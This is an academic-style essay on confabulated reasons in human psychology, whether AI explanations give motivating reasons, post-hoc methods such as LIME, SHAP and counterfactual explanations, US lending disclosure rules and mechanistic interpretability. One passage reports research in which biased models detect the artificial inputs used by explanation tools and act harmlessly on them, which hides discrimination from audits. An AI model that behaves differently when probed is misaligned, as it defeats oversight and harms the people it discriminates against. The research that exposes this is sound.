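In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to what caused their own judgements. In one experiment, 52 people in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. From left to right, 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent chose each pair. When the experimenters asked for reasons, people mentioned features of the stockings, such as the knit or the sheerness. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice. A study of 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns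 also found that people favoured items on the right.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that when people are asked why they made a choice, they answer by consulting their theories about what would plausibly lead someone to make it. If so, they give a causally adequate explanation, which may or may not cite the actual cause. An observer with the same theories could have given the same explanation.

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) doubt that the stockings experiment shows this. Shoppers probably examined the pairs from left to right, comparing each with the best so far. Anyone who switches when the next pair seems at least as good will tend to finish on the right. Position then affects the choice only by setting the order of comparison, so a shopper who says she compared quality, not position, is telling the truth.

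Her claim that the last pair was sheerer is still false. But she may have believed it when she chose, and people can act on false beliefs, as the spinach eater does. The experiment is good evidence that people overlook influences on their judgements, but weaker evidence that they did not act on the reasons they gave.

If position had made no difference, each pair would have attracted about 13 people. The right-hand pair attracted about 21, which suggests that position affected the totals, but nobody can say which of those 21 people would otherwise have chosen another pair. In 1978, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made the related complaint that Nisbett and Wilson often expected people to report influences that only a comparison between groups could reveal.

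### Defending a choice one did not make

To study individual answers, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Each person saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

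People noticed the switch at the time in about 13 per cent of these trials. Including those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raises the figure to no more than 26 per cent. In the other trials, people explained why they preferred a face they had turned down, sometimes citing features that only that face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked was not wearing any. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*.

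The man explained his choice by citing an earring that appeared only in the photograph he had rejected. The earring could not have attracted him to the other photograph, so his stated reason was plainly not his real one, which is less clear in the stockings experiment. But switching the photographs also gave people false evidence about what they had chosen. The experiment shows that people can give convincing reasons without drawing on any memory of their real ones, though they might still draw on such memories when nobody has switched the photographs.

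Johansson and colleagues compared the reasons people gave for switched and unswitched photographs. Raters found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain the two sets of reasons were. The comparison is suggestive, but such ratings could easily miss a difference in where the reasons came from, just as a true story and a well-told lie can sound alike.

Other critics suspect that people noticed the switch and were too polite to mention it, or that they had hardly any preference between two similar faces. Later studies help answer the second objection. Hall and colleagues (2010) ran a tasting stall in a supermarket, where 180 customers chose between two jams or two teas and then tasted their choice again, but from a jar with a hidden second compartment that held the other product. Customers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams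 were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In 2012 the same group reversed the meaning of statements in a survey on moral questions. Of 160 people, 69 per cent accepted at least one of two reversed answers as their own, and many argued for the reversed position.

### Cushman on why people rationalise

In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman accepts that people often invent reasons after they act, and asks how this might benefit them. By *rationalization* he means working out beliefs and desires that would have made an act reasonable, and then adopting them. He does not regard this as a failed attempt to recall the real causes. Besides reasoning, people act from instinct, habit and social custom, which evolution, trial and error and other people's experience have shaped. An act can therefore reflect information the person does not consciously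 have, and rationalization turns some of it into beliefs she can reason with.

Suppose a cook always boils kidney beans hard before stewing them, because her mother did. When her son asks why, she says that the beans would otherwise make people ill. She has never thought this before, so it cannot be why she boiled them. But it is true, because boiling destroys a toxin in the beans. The next time she considers putting them straight into a slow cooker, her new belief may stop her.

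The benefit of rationalising depends on what caused the act. Suppose that Herbert turns April down out of unacknowledged prejudice, and later persuades himself that people from her neighbourhood make unreliable managers. He has turned his prejudice into a belief, and he will probably discriminate more confidently next time. Cushman's argument plausibly explains why people tend to rationalise, but it gives little reason to trust any particular rationalisation.

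To test whether choices change preferences, psychologists have often asked people to rank items, choose between two they like about equally, and rank them all again. The chosen item usually rises in the second ranking. But Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that this could happen even if no preference changed, because rankings are imprecise and the choice itself is a sign that the person liked that item more all along.

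Choice blindness experiments avoid the problem because researchers can assign people a choice they never made. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people about political issues and secretly moved some of their answers to the opposite side. People corrected about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again, later in the session and a week afterwards, their views had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those also asked to explain the answers, and a second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. This is good evidence that a reason that did not cause an act, or even an act that never took place, can affect what someone later thinks, but it does not show that the later views were any better.

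### What standard a later reason should meet

If the woman tells her friend that she took the job for the money, she is normally claiming that the money led her to take it. The claim is false if the salary played no part and she would have taken the job anyway to be near her sister. A possible backup reason makes the test harder to apply, as with the car that an anti-theft device would have stopped. But the standard is still the ordinary one for actual causes, plus the requirement from the climber's case that her wish for the money led to the act in the right way.

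A person defending an act can instead be judged on whether their reasons are sound, even if those reasons did not cause the act. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of an American appeal judge reviewing a trial. The appeal judge checks the ruling for errors and assesses its reasons, without trying to discover the trial judge's true motives. The ruling can pass even if the trial judge reached it on a hunch and found the legal arguments afterwards. This standard works because anyone can check the arguments, but it would not resolve April's complaint, which is about what moved Herbert.

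A reason can also serve as a commitment. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that people who give reasons for their decisions often then regulate their thoughts and actions to fit those reasons. If the woman has told everyone that money matters most to her, she may begin to choose accordingly. Her friend can then use the explanation to predict her next decision, even if it was wrong about the last one. A reason of this kind should be judged by whether she later acts on it and whether it is a good reason to act on.

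Someone who can offer only a justification or a commitment should not present it as a cause. The cook could say "boiling them makes them safe" without claiming this was why she boiled them.

### Whether AI models can have reasons

People apply all of these standards to one another, but it is disputed whether any explanation of an AI model can meet the first. Baum and colleagues think one can. In their main example, Herbert is no longer prejudiced, and an AI system recommends applicants for him to shortlist. He puts April in the top three, but the system does not. It may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that applicants with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell which, so whatever he decides is arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that he needs to know the system's motivating reasons to compare them with his own.

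They propose a functional notion of a motivating reason, as information that plays a certain role in determining the output, and do not claim that the system is aware of anything. An explanation must refer to information that actually contributed to the recommendation, "and not to confabulations", although it may leave out the less important parts. It should also give the weight of each piece of information and show how the pieces interact. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as a sign of poor character and as cancelling the credit April would otherwise get for her degree. Herbert may agree about the facts and still disagree about how they should count.

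Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, sets a lower standard for explanations. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We predict a chess computer most easily by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, whatever its circuits are doing. Zerilli argues that people can often use an explanation of this form to judge whether a decision was justified, provided the explanation tracks how the system behaves.

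Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects both proposals. He divides theories of reason explanation into two families. On causal or dispositional theories, a motivating reason involves taking something to count in favour of the act, and it is unclear how an opaque model's internal states could amount to doing so. On interpretative theories, an explanation must show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought it a good idea, which requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns. Graff thinks that opaque models have no such concerns, and that talk of their reasons may lead people to rely on the models too much. He prefers to call the explanations causal. His doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026),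 extends the argument to moral reasons, which he thinks AI systems lack because they do not share in our "form of life".

Herbert can learn much of what he needs within the terms Graff sets. Suppose the system gives April 42 points. Herbert deletes the degree from her application, and the score stays at 42. He restores the degree and deletes the bribe, and it rises to 60. When he deletes both, it falls to 50. He now knows that the degree adds ten points without the bribe and nothing with it, and that the bribe by itself lowers the score by eight points. Through these ordinary interventions, he can find the cancelling effect that Baum and colleagues describe without attributing reasons to anything.

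They do not explain why a bribe by April's mother should count against April. If Herbert had marked her down for it, she could ask him why, and he would have to defend the judgement or give it up. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) makes a similar point about the law, where having to give reasons is meant to improve the decision itself, and concludes that this is unlikely when a predictive machine replaces the human decision-maker. A language model can answer in words, but its answer may not report what produced the score.

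So Graff seems right that these are not reason explanations in the full sense. Defining reasons functionally is harmless, but the word "reason" could lead April to think that someone considered the bribe relevant. Baum and colleagues also face a problem that does not depend on the word. They suggest obtaining the reasons from a simpler model that gives roughly the same recommendations for similar applicants. Matching recommendations would satisfy Zerilli, but they do not ensure that the cited information contributed to April's score, which Baum and colleagues themselves require for avoiding confabulation.

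Babic and colleagues conclude that such methods are presented as giving motivating reasons but give justifying ones at most. They would prefer that people justify using a system by its reliability and by how it distributes benefits and harms. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, is more hopeful about the explanations. He argues that they can give the public justifying reasons for an opaque system's outputs, and that some uncertainty is unavoidable in human science too. For a system that allocates donated organs, a good justification of the overall pattern may matter most. But April could accept that Herbert's system is reliable on average and still want to know whether her race lowered her score, which requires a causal answer.

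## Explanations fitted to a model's outputs

Herbert got part of the way to a causal answer for April by deleting items from her application and watching her score. Engineers have automated this procedure in several ways, most of which don't require access to the model's internals. These methods run the model on many inputs, record its outputs and fit an explanation to them. The result is a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate procedure or a later statement supplies after the decision is made or the model is built.

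Watson (2022) argues in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* that people who ask for these explanations want to know causes. In his example, a very accurate program diagnoses a man called Jack with a rare disease, although Jack has no symptoms and the treatment is dangerous. The software company tells Jack and his doctor to accept the diagnosis because the program is usually right. Watson thinks they need to know what in Jack's record led to it. If lowering only the heart rate in the record makes the diagnosis disappear, then the recorded heart rate was a cause of the diagnosis. This assumes that a model can contain causes and effects, which is open to dispute.

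### Local surrogates

A *surrogate model* is a simple model that someone fits to the outputs of a complex one and offers as its explanation. A local surrogate imitates the complex model only in the neighbourhood of one case. The best-known method for making one is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. To explain why a bank's model refused an applicant, an engineer using LIME would take these steps:

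1. Make many altered copies of the application, with different incomes, debts and so on.
2. Run the bank's model on each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, so that copies closer to the real application count for more.
4. Fit a simple formula to the outputs, usually a sum in which each feature has its own coefficient.
5. Present the largest coefficients as the explanation.

In step 4, the engineer looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

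Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*),

where *f* is the bank's model, *z* is an altered copy, π(*z*) is its weight, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty that grows with the complexity of *g*. Watson compares the result to a tangent, a straight line that follows a curve closely at one point and leaves it further away. A coefficient for income may therefore be right for someone earning 40,000 and wrong for someone earning 90,000.

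The explanation also depends on how the engineer alters the copies. A common method changes each feature separately, which can create very unlikely applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building biased models with an extra component that detected the artificial copies and applied a harmless rule to them. The models still discriminated against real people, but the explanations showed no sign of it.

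### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each contributed. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied it to models in 2017, in a method called SHAP. The features of an application take the place of the team members, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output.

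Let *N* be the set of all *n* features, and let *v*(*S*) be the output we expect when only the features in the set *S* have the applicant's values. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the difference that feature *i* makes when we add it to the features in *S*. The first is the proportion of all possible orders of adding features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average contribution over all orders. With two features there are two orders, and each counts for a half.

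This leaves open how to handle the features outside *S*. One option is *conditioning*, which averages the outputs for real applicants who share the applicant's values for the features in *S*. The other is *intervening*, which gives everyone the applicant's values for those features, leaves their other features unchanged, and averages the new outputs.

Watson illustrates the difference with a drug that all the men in a population take and none of the women do. If the people who take it recover more often, this could be because of the drug or because they are men. Assigning the drug at random breaks the connection between taking it and sex.

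### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "if you had earned 4,000 more, the bank would have approved your loan". Sandra Wachter and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, gives their formula, in which an algorithm searches for the altered application *x*′ that solves

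min over *x*′, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *x* is the real application and *y*′ is the output the applicant wanted. The first term penalises an altered application for missing that output, and λ controls how heavily. The second term penalises it for being far from the real one. To calculate the distance *d*, the algorithm divides the change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical applicant is from the median, and adds up the results. If this deviation is 20,000 for income and 8,000 for savings, an extra 4,000 of income adds 0.2 to the distance and an extra 4,000 of savings adds 0.5.

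Baron's example is Sara, who is 25, earns 60,000, has savings of 20,000 and owes 200,000. The bank refuses her a loan. It then tells her that any one of three changes would have reversed the decision: 4,000 more in income, 4,000 more in savings, or being six years younger. (Baron writes that she was too young, but on his figures she was too old.)

### A lender that uses only postcodes

Suppose a bank's model approves everyone with a good postcode and refuses everyone else. It also receives each applicant's income but makes no use of it. Among 200 applicants, the decisions are as follows:

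| | Good postcode | Bad postcode |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 95 approved | 5 refused |
| Low income | 5 approved | 95 refused |

An analyst who has the incomes and the decisions, but not the addresses, might fit the rule "the model approves high incomes". The rule matches 95 approvals and 95 refusals, or 190 of the 200 decisions. But if the analyst changes only the income on each application and runs the model again, none of the decisions will change. Changing only the postcode would change all 200.

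*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output. The income rule gives the same output as the model 95 per cent of the time (its behavioural faithfulness), but it relies on a factor that the model never used.

Surrogates can avoid this mistake, which came from leaving out a feature. If the analyst also had the addresses, a rule about postcodes would match all 200 decisions. LIME would also get the right answer if it altered income and postcode separately, because a coefficient of 1 for a good postcode and 0 for a high income would fit every altered copy exactly. But if every high earner had a good postcode and every low earner a bad one, the income rule and the postcode rule would both match all 200 decisions, and fitting to the real applicants could not distinguish them.

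Shapley values can go wrong even when the analyst has both features. Ruth has a high income and a good postcode, so the model approves her. Counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, her output is 1 and the average is 0.5. These are the values of *v*(*S*) for her:

| Features in *S* | By conditioning | By intervening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100/200 = 0.5 | 100/200 = 0.5 |
| Income | 95/100 = 0.95 | 100/200 = 0.5 |
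| Postcode | 100/100 = 1 | 200/200 = 1 |
| Both | 95/95 = 1 | 200/200 = 1 |

The columns differ only for income. Of the 100 real applicants with high incomes, the model approved 95. But if we gave all 200 applicants a high income and left their postcodes unchanged, the model would still approve only 100.

Conditioning gives Ruth these Shapley values:

- Income: ½(0.95 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.225
- Postcode: ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.95) = 0.275

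Intervening gives these:

- Income: ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0
- Postcode: ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

Each pair adds up to 0.5, the difference between Ruth's output and the average. Conditioning gives income nearly as much of the total as it gives postcode, although income did not affect any decision.

The figure of 0.225 correctly measures how much Ruth's income would help someone guess the model's decision. Watson thinks that disputes about whether an explanation is faithful often confuse faithfulness to the model with faithfulness to the process that generated the data. A researcher studying how wealth and neighbourhood are related might well prefer values computed by conditioning, but someone who wants to know why the model approved Ruth needs values computed by intervention.

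The statements "it approves high incomes" and "it approves good postcodes" were both made after the decisions, so neither caused any of them. The first is a bad explanation because income did not cause the decisions either. It is still plausible, because many lenders do approve people for their incomes, and a lender that considered only income would have made 190 of the same decisions. The analyst is in much the same position as the shoppers who said they had chosen the sheerest of four identical pairs of stockings, except that the analyst can change the incomes and see whether the decisions change.

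### What a counterfactual explanation leaves out

Yu-Liang Chou and colleagues complained in a 2022 review that nobody had shown whether counterfactual explanations give information about causes. In response, Baron applies the test for causes used by Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Sara's income, savings and age all pass it, because changing any one of them alone would change the output.

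Some counterfactual explanations change several features together. The bank might tell Sara that it would have approved her if she had earned 4,000 more and been married, although neither change alone would have been enough. Baron treats the two features as a single variable, which passes the test, and calls each feature *part of a cause*. He concludes that counterfactual explanations always provide some genuine causal information.

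Baron's definition of part of a cause is too broad. If we change both the income and the postcode of a refused applicant at the postcode bank, the decision changes. Income and postcode together are therefore a cause, so income counts as part of a cause even though it did not affect the decision. We can fix this by counting a feature as part of a cause only if changing the other features alone would not have changed the decision.

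A search for the smallest change will always meet this condition, because dropping an unnecessary change reduces the distance from the original application. But some methods are also designed to keep the altered application similar to those of real people. Since 95 per cent of people with good postcodes have high incomes, such a method might well list both a good postcode and a high income as things a refused low earner needed. Baron's guarantee therefore holds for the simplest version of the method but not for every version.

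Baron also argues that these explanations are often incomplete, and here his case is strong. Sara might also have got the loan if she had owed nothing. If so, her debt would be a cause by the same test, but the search would probably leave it out because paying off 200,000 is such a large change.

Such an omission can matter a great deal. Baron imagines Alex, an applicant who suspects that the bank refused him because of his race. A dishonest bank could define distance so that changing race always counted as a larger change than any other. Every statement it gave Alex would be true, but none would mention race. An honest bank might also leave out race, because many methods consider only changes that people can make.

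Baron's solution is to give people two lists. The first would contain every cause and every part of a cause, with a guarantee that it was complete, and people could search it for the features that concerned them. The second would contain the smallest feasible changes.

Making the complete list could take a very long time. A model with six features has 63 possible groups of features to test, while one with 20 has 1,048,575, and each group can take many combinations of values. Testing only the groups that include race would still leave about half the work. Baron accepts that nobody has yet shown that making a complete list is feasible. Even a complete list might not help Alex if the model doesn't take race as an input but uses a postcode that correlates with it.

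### Randomised weights and impossibility theorems

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether *saliency maps*, a popular type of explanation, depend on the model at all. These maps highlight the parts of an image that are supposed to have mattered most to a model's output. The researchers took trained neural networks and replaced their weights, the numbers learned in training, with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so any map that had reflected it should have changed.

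Some maps changed, but others, including those made by guided backpropagation, stayed much the same and still outlined the objects in the pictures, as a simple edge-finding program would. Replacing the weights is an intervention in which the model is the cause and the explanation is the effect. A map that stays the same when the weights are replaced cannot be showing what the network learned. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent them. In 2022, Adebayo and others reported that several methods may fail to reveal a misleading clue in the data unless the user already knows what to look for.

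Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It covers methods whose feature values add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and whose values for the sum of two models are the sums of the values for each. Shapley values have both properties. They showed that if the models are flexible enough, such a method can do no better than random guessing when someone uses it to infer, for example, whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output.

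A model with one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose that five incomes are equally common, and two models score them as follows:

| Income | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For someone earning 60,000, the Shapley value of income is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in both models. But a rise to 70,000 would improve her score in model A and more than halve it in model B. The value of 0.2 is correct, and income is a real cause of the score, but the value doesn't help predict the effect of a rise. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs, which here means entering 70,000.

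In 2025 Eric Günther and colleagues took a similar approach in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They count an explanation as informative only if it narrows the range of functions the model might be computing, and they prove that many popular explanations of complex models do not narrow it. These theorems are about what the methods can guarantee, so a particular Shapley value may still be useful to someone who already knows the model is simple.

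### One output, the whole model and the world

An explanation of a model can target a single output, the behaviour of the whole model, or the part of the world that the model is about. Suppose another bank's model uses postcodes for applicants under 30 and incomes for everyone else. If it refuses a 40-year-old, her income caused the refusal and her postcode had no effect, even though the model as a whole does use postcodes. An auditor could study a thousand refusals of older applicants without discovering that the model uses postcodes, so Baron suggests checking, before a bank uses a model, whether race is a cause in any possible case.

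Scientists often hope to learn about the world as well as the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it are not enough for this. A reliable model's predictions match what happens, and a faithful explanation matches the model, but even together these do not show that the model reaches its predictions in the way that the world produces the outcomes.

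Watson describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It gave patients with asthma a low risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their risk of dying. "Asthma lowered the predicted risk" was a correct causal explanation of the model's outputs. But a hospital that concluded that asthma itself lowers the risk of dying might stop sending these patients straight to intensive care.

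Oh and Jin's main example comes from a 2021 study by Alex DeGrave and colleagues, who trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks were using the edges of the images and the markers that distinguish left from right, as well as signs of disease. The researchers confirmed that the markers mattered by swapping them between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers correlated with the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals, where that correlation did not hold.

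The maps had been faithful, but they highlighted the markers in the same way as the lungs. People needed knowledge of hospitals and diseases to see that the markers were a misleading clue.

Testing a model at new hospitals would not expose every misleading clue. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning might be related to diagnosis in both of their datasets. If the two went together in every patient that researchers could find, a model that used only positioning would make the same predictions as one that used only signs of disease, and testing on more patients would not distinguish them. Researchers would need a sick patient positioned as healthy patients are, which they could get by editing an image or finding a ward that positions everyone in the same way. The bank's analyst would face the same problem if income and postcode always went together, but could solve it by typing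 a different income into the form.

Oh and Jin also consider a model that predicts every case correctly without relying on any misleading clue. They argue that its internal structure could still differ from that of the world, because different mechanisms can give the same results. One reply is to allow only models whose structure follows known causal relations. An explanation faithful to such a model might then describe the world correctly, but Oh and Jin point out that the correct structure would have come from the researchers' assumptions.

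They conclude that explanations of models can suggest hypotheses about how the world works, but that even these hypotheses need some support from outside the model before they are worth taking seriously. That seems right, and Darwin's critics made the same demand when they asked for independent evidence of gemmules.

### Uses that need less than the actual cause

Yao (2021) argues in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* that people want explanations of models for different purposes, and that we should judge each explanation by the changes it helps someone make. An engineer who wants to repair a model needs to know its inner workings, while someone deciding whether to use it at all needs to know how it fits into the organisation around it.

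People who only want to predict a model's decisions may not need to know what causes them. A mortgage broker could use the income rule to decide which clients to send to the postcode bank, and she would be right 95 per cent of the time. The rule would stop working if she moved to a town where rich and poor people lived in the same streets.

Advice on reapplying requires more, because Sara needs to know what would get her approved next time. She does not need to know everything that caused her refusal, and she may not care about the causes at all if the bank has since changed its model. The income rule would be useless for this at the postcode bank, because an applicant could double her income and be refused again. A counterfactual explanation is much better suited, even if it leaves out most of the causes.

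The explanation can still mislead Sara about what to do. The bank can change one entry on a form and leave the others alone, but Sara may not be able to change one circumstance without affecting others. If she moves to a better postcode, her rent may rise and her savings fall. Good advice must therefore take account of how her circumstances affect one another, which the bank's model may not represent.

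Alex has the most demanding purpose. He wants to challenge the refusal, so he needs to know whether his race was among its actual causes. He cannot learn this from a list of things that would have got him the loan, or from an explanation that may have left out some of the causes.

### The reasons US lenders have to give

American law requires lenders to give actual reasons for refusing credit, though not all of them. Under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issues to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender's statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the refusal (*§ 1002.9 Notifications*). Telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

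The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, still required in August 2026 that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason, and must disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Baron's complete list of causes would include far more than the commentary requires.

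A plausible reason does not explain a decision unless it led to that decision. In a case in ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026), a bank refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a good credit record and a sufficient income because it could not determine whether the income would continue. The bank asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as the reason, which would have sounded plausible. The journal advised against this because the applicant's current income was not why the bank had refused.

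The postcode bank would likewise break the rule if it told a refused applicant that her income was too low. This could happen if it chose its reasons by computing Shapley values. For a low earner with a bad postcode, conditioning gives values of −0.225 for income and −0.275 for postcode, so the bank might list income as its second reason. Intervening gives 0 and −0.5, which would leave only the postcode.

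The commentary accepts several methods for choosing reasons. In one of them, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and cites the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose a bank adds up points and requires 75:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 45 | −15 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 12 | −7 |
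| Debt | 25 | 20 | +5 |
| Total | 60 | 77 | −17 |

The bank would cite income and then length of residence. When a model adds up points, these differences are exactly the Shapley values we would get by intervening. Raising the applicant's income points to the average would bring her to 75 and get her the loan. Raising her residence points to the average would bring her only to 67, but the bank may still cite length of residence. So the law accepts a factor that contributed to a low score, even if raising it to the average would not have changed the decision.

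In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so there is no separate column of points to compare. The CFPB issued circulars on this in 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 circular, the agency wrote that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the checklist did not accurately reflect their principal reasons. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn in May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the 2023 circular as withdrawn at the same time. The requirement to give principal reasons remains in Regulation B and applies to credit scoring systems of any kind. The agency changed other parts of the regulation in April and May 2026, but its summary in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* mentions no change to the rules on giving reasons.

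Colorado will soon require a different kind of disclosure. From January 2027, banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This will help someone whose income the bank has recorded wrongly. But a customer of the postcode bank could see both her income and her postcode in the data without learning which of them had mattered.

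Learning that her postcode was the reason might not be enough to challenge the decision either, even if good postcodes in her city mostly belonged to white people. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that the April 2026 rule removed liability under Regulation B for neutral criteria that merely have unequal effects. Using a criterion such as postcode now counts as discrimination only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. The customer would therefore have to show why the bank chose to score postcodes, and she could not learn that from an explanation fitted to the model's outputs.

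## Explanations of a model's internal computation

Two banks' models could give every applicant the same answer but reach it by different steps. Nobody could tell the models apart by changing entries on a form and watching the outputs, but an engineer with access to both models could look at the steps. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain neural networks by describing what happens inside them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, say the field aims to uncover "underlying causal mechanisms", and argue that philosophers should help examine its assumptions. One of these assumptions is that a network has causal mechanisms.

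A neural network consists of calculating units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The number it passes on is its *activation*. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations vary with the input.

### Whether a network has causes in it

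*Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* (Buijsman, 2026) gives two arguments that a machine-learning model is a mathematical object, so that causal claims strictly apply only to the computer running it.

One argument starts from how models are trained. Engineers supply pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and a training procedure searches for a function that fits them. Someone who asks for an explanation of the model wants to understand this function, not the chips that compute it. A function, like the fact that 3 does not divide 23, does not cause anything.

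The other argument is that a model is software. The same program can run on many machines, and it sets a standard that a machine can fail to meet. If a damaged chip makes a laptop give the wrong answer to a sum, the laptop has malfunctioned but the program has not changed. Several philosophers of computing conclude that software is an abstract specification, distinct from any machine that runs it, and Buijsman applies their view to models.

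Buijsman proposes that an explanation can rely on dependence without causation. Even if the input doesn't cause the output, the output would have been different if the input had been, which is what the counterfactual theory of explanation requires. Buijsman removes the word "cause" from Woodward's definition of an intervention and finds that the conditions still make sense. For example, an analyst who types a new income into a form overrides whatever normally determines that entry, and the change can affect the output only through the model's function.

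Without causes, it is harder to say why the input explains the output and not the reverse. Buijsman notes that outsiders can often work out what data a model was trained on, and that counterfactual methods calculate the nearest input that would give a chosen output. He answers that any machine running the model has to process the input first, and that overwriting the output would leave the input unchanged. This is a large concession, because if we need the order of events in a machine to tell which explains which, then an explanation of an output is at least partly about the machine.

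Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher had taken the opposite view in 2021. In their example of a network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms, they treat each layer's operations as causal processes and the signals between neurons as causal interactions. They don't see the network's complexity as a problem, because mechanisms can be complicated.

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that their causal talk is "purely analogical". The theories they rely on define causal processes physically, for example by the transfer of energy when two particles collide, whereas the layers of a network pass on numbers. Páez does not think the computer's electronics can supply the physical process these theories require. He argues that nobody could match the electrical events to the mathematical operations, and that each run uses different physical parts of the computer.

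The point about different parts is correct, but an activation can still explain an output. Boiling can explain why a flask cracks, whichever molecules strike the glass. Similarly, an activation of 7 ensures that the computer is in one of the electrical states that lead to a certain output. Engineers do not need to trace the electricity, because they can replace the 7 with a 9 in a line of code and the machine will behave accordingly. Páez himself thinks that a counterfactual theory such as Woodward's would have suited networks better than the physical theories that Erasmus and colleagues chose.

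He also claims that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, the ones between input and output, because many settings would fit the training data equally well. But this shows only that nobody can work out the weights from the data. An engineer who has the model can read them from a file. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) emphasize this direct access in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like, but they may still not understand what the network is doing.

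The dispute makes little difference to these experiments, because as long as the computer works properly, someone who sides with Buijsman can read "is caused by" as "depends on" without changing any result.

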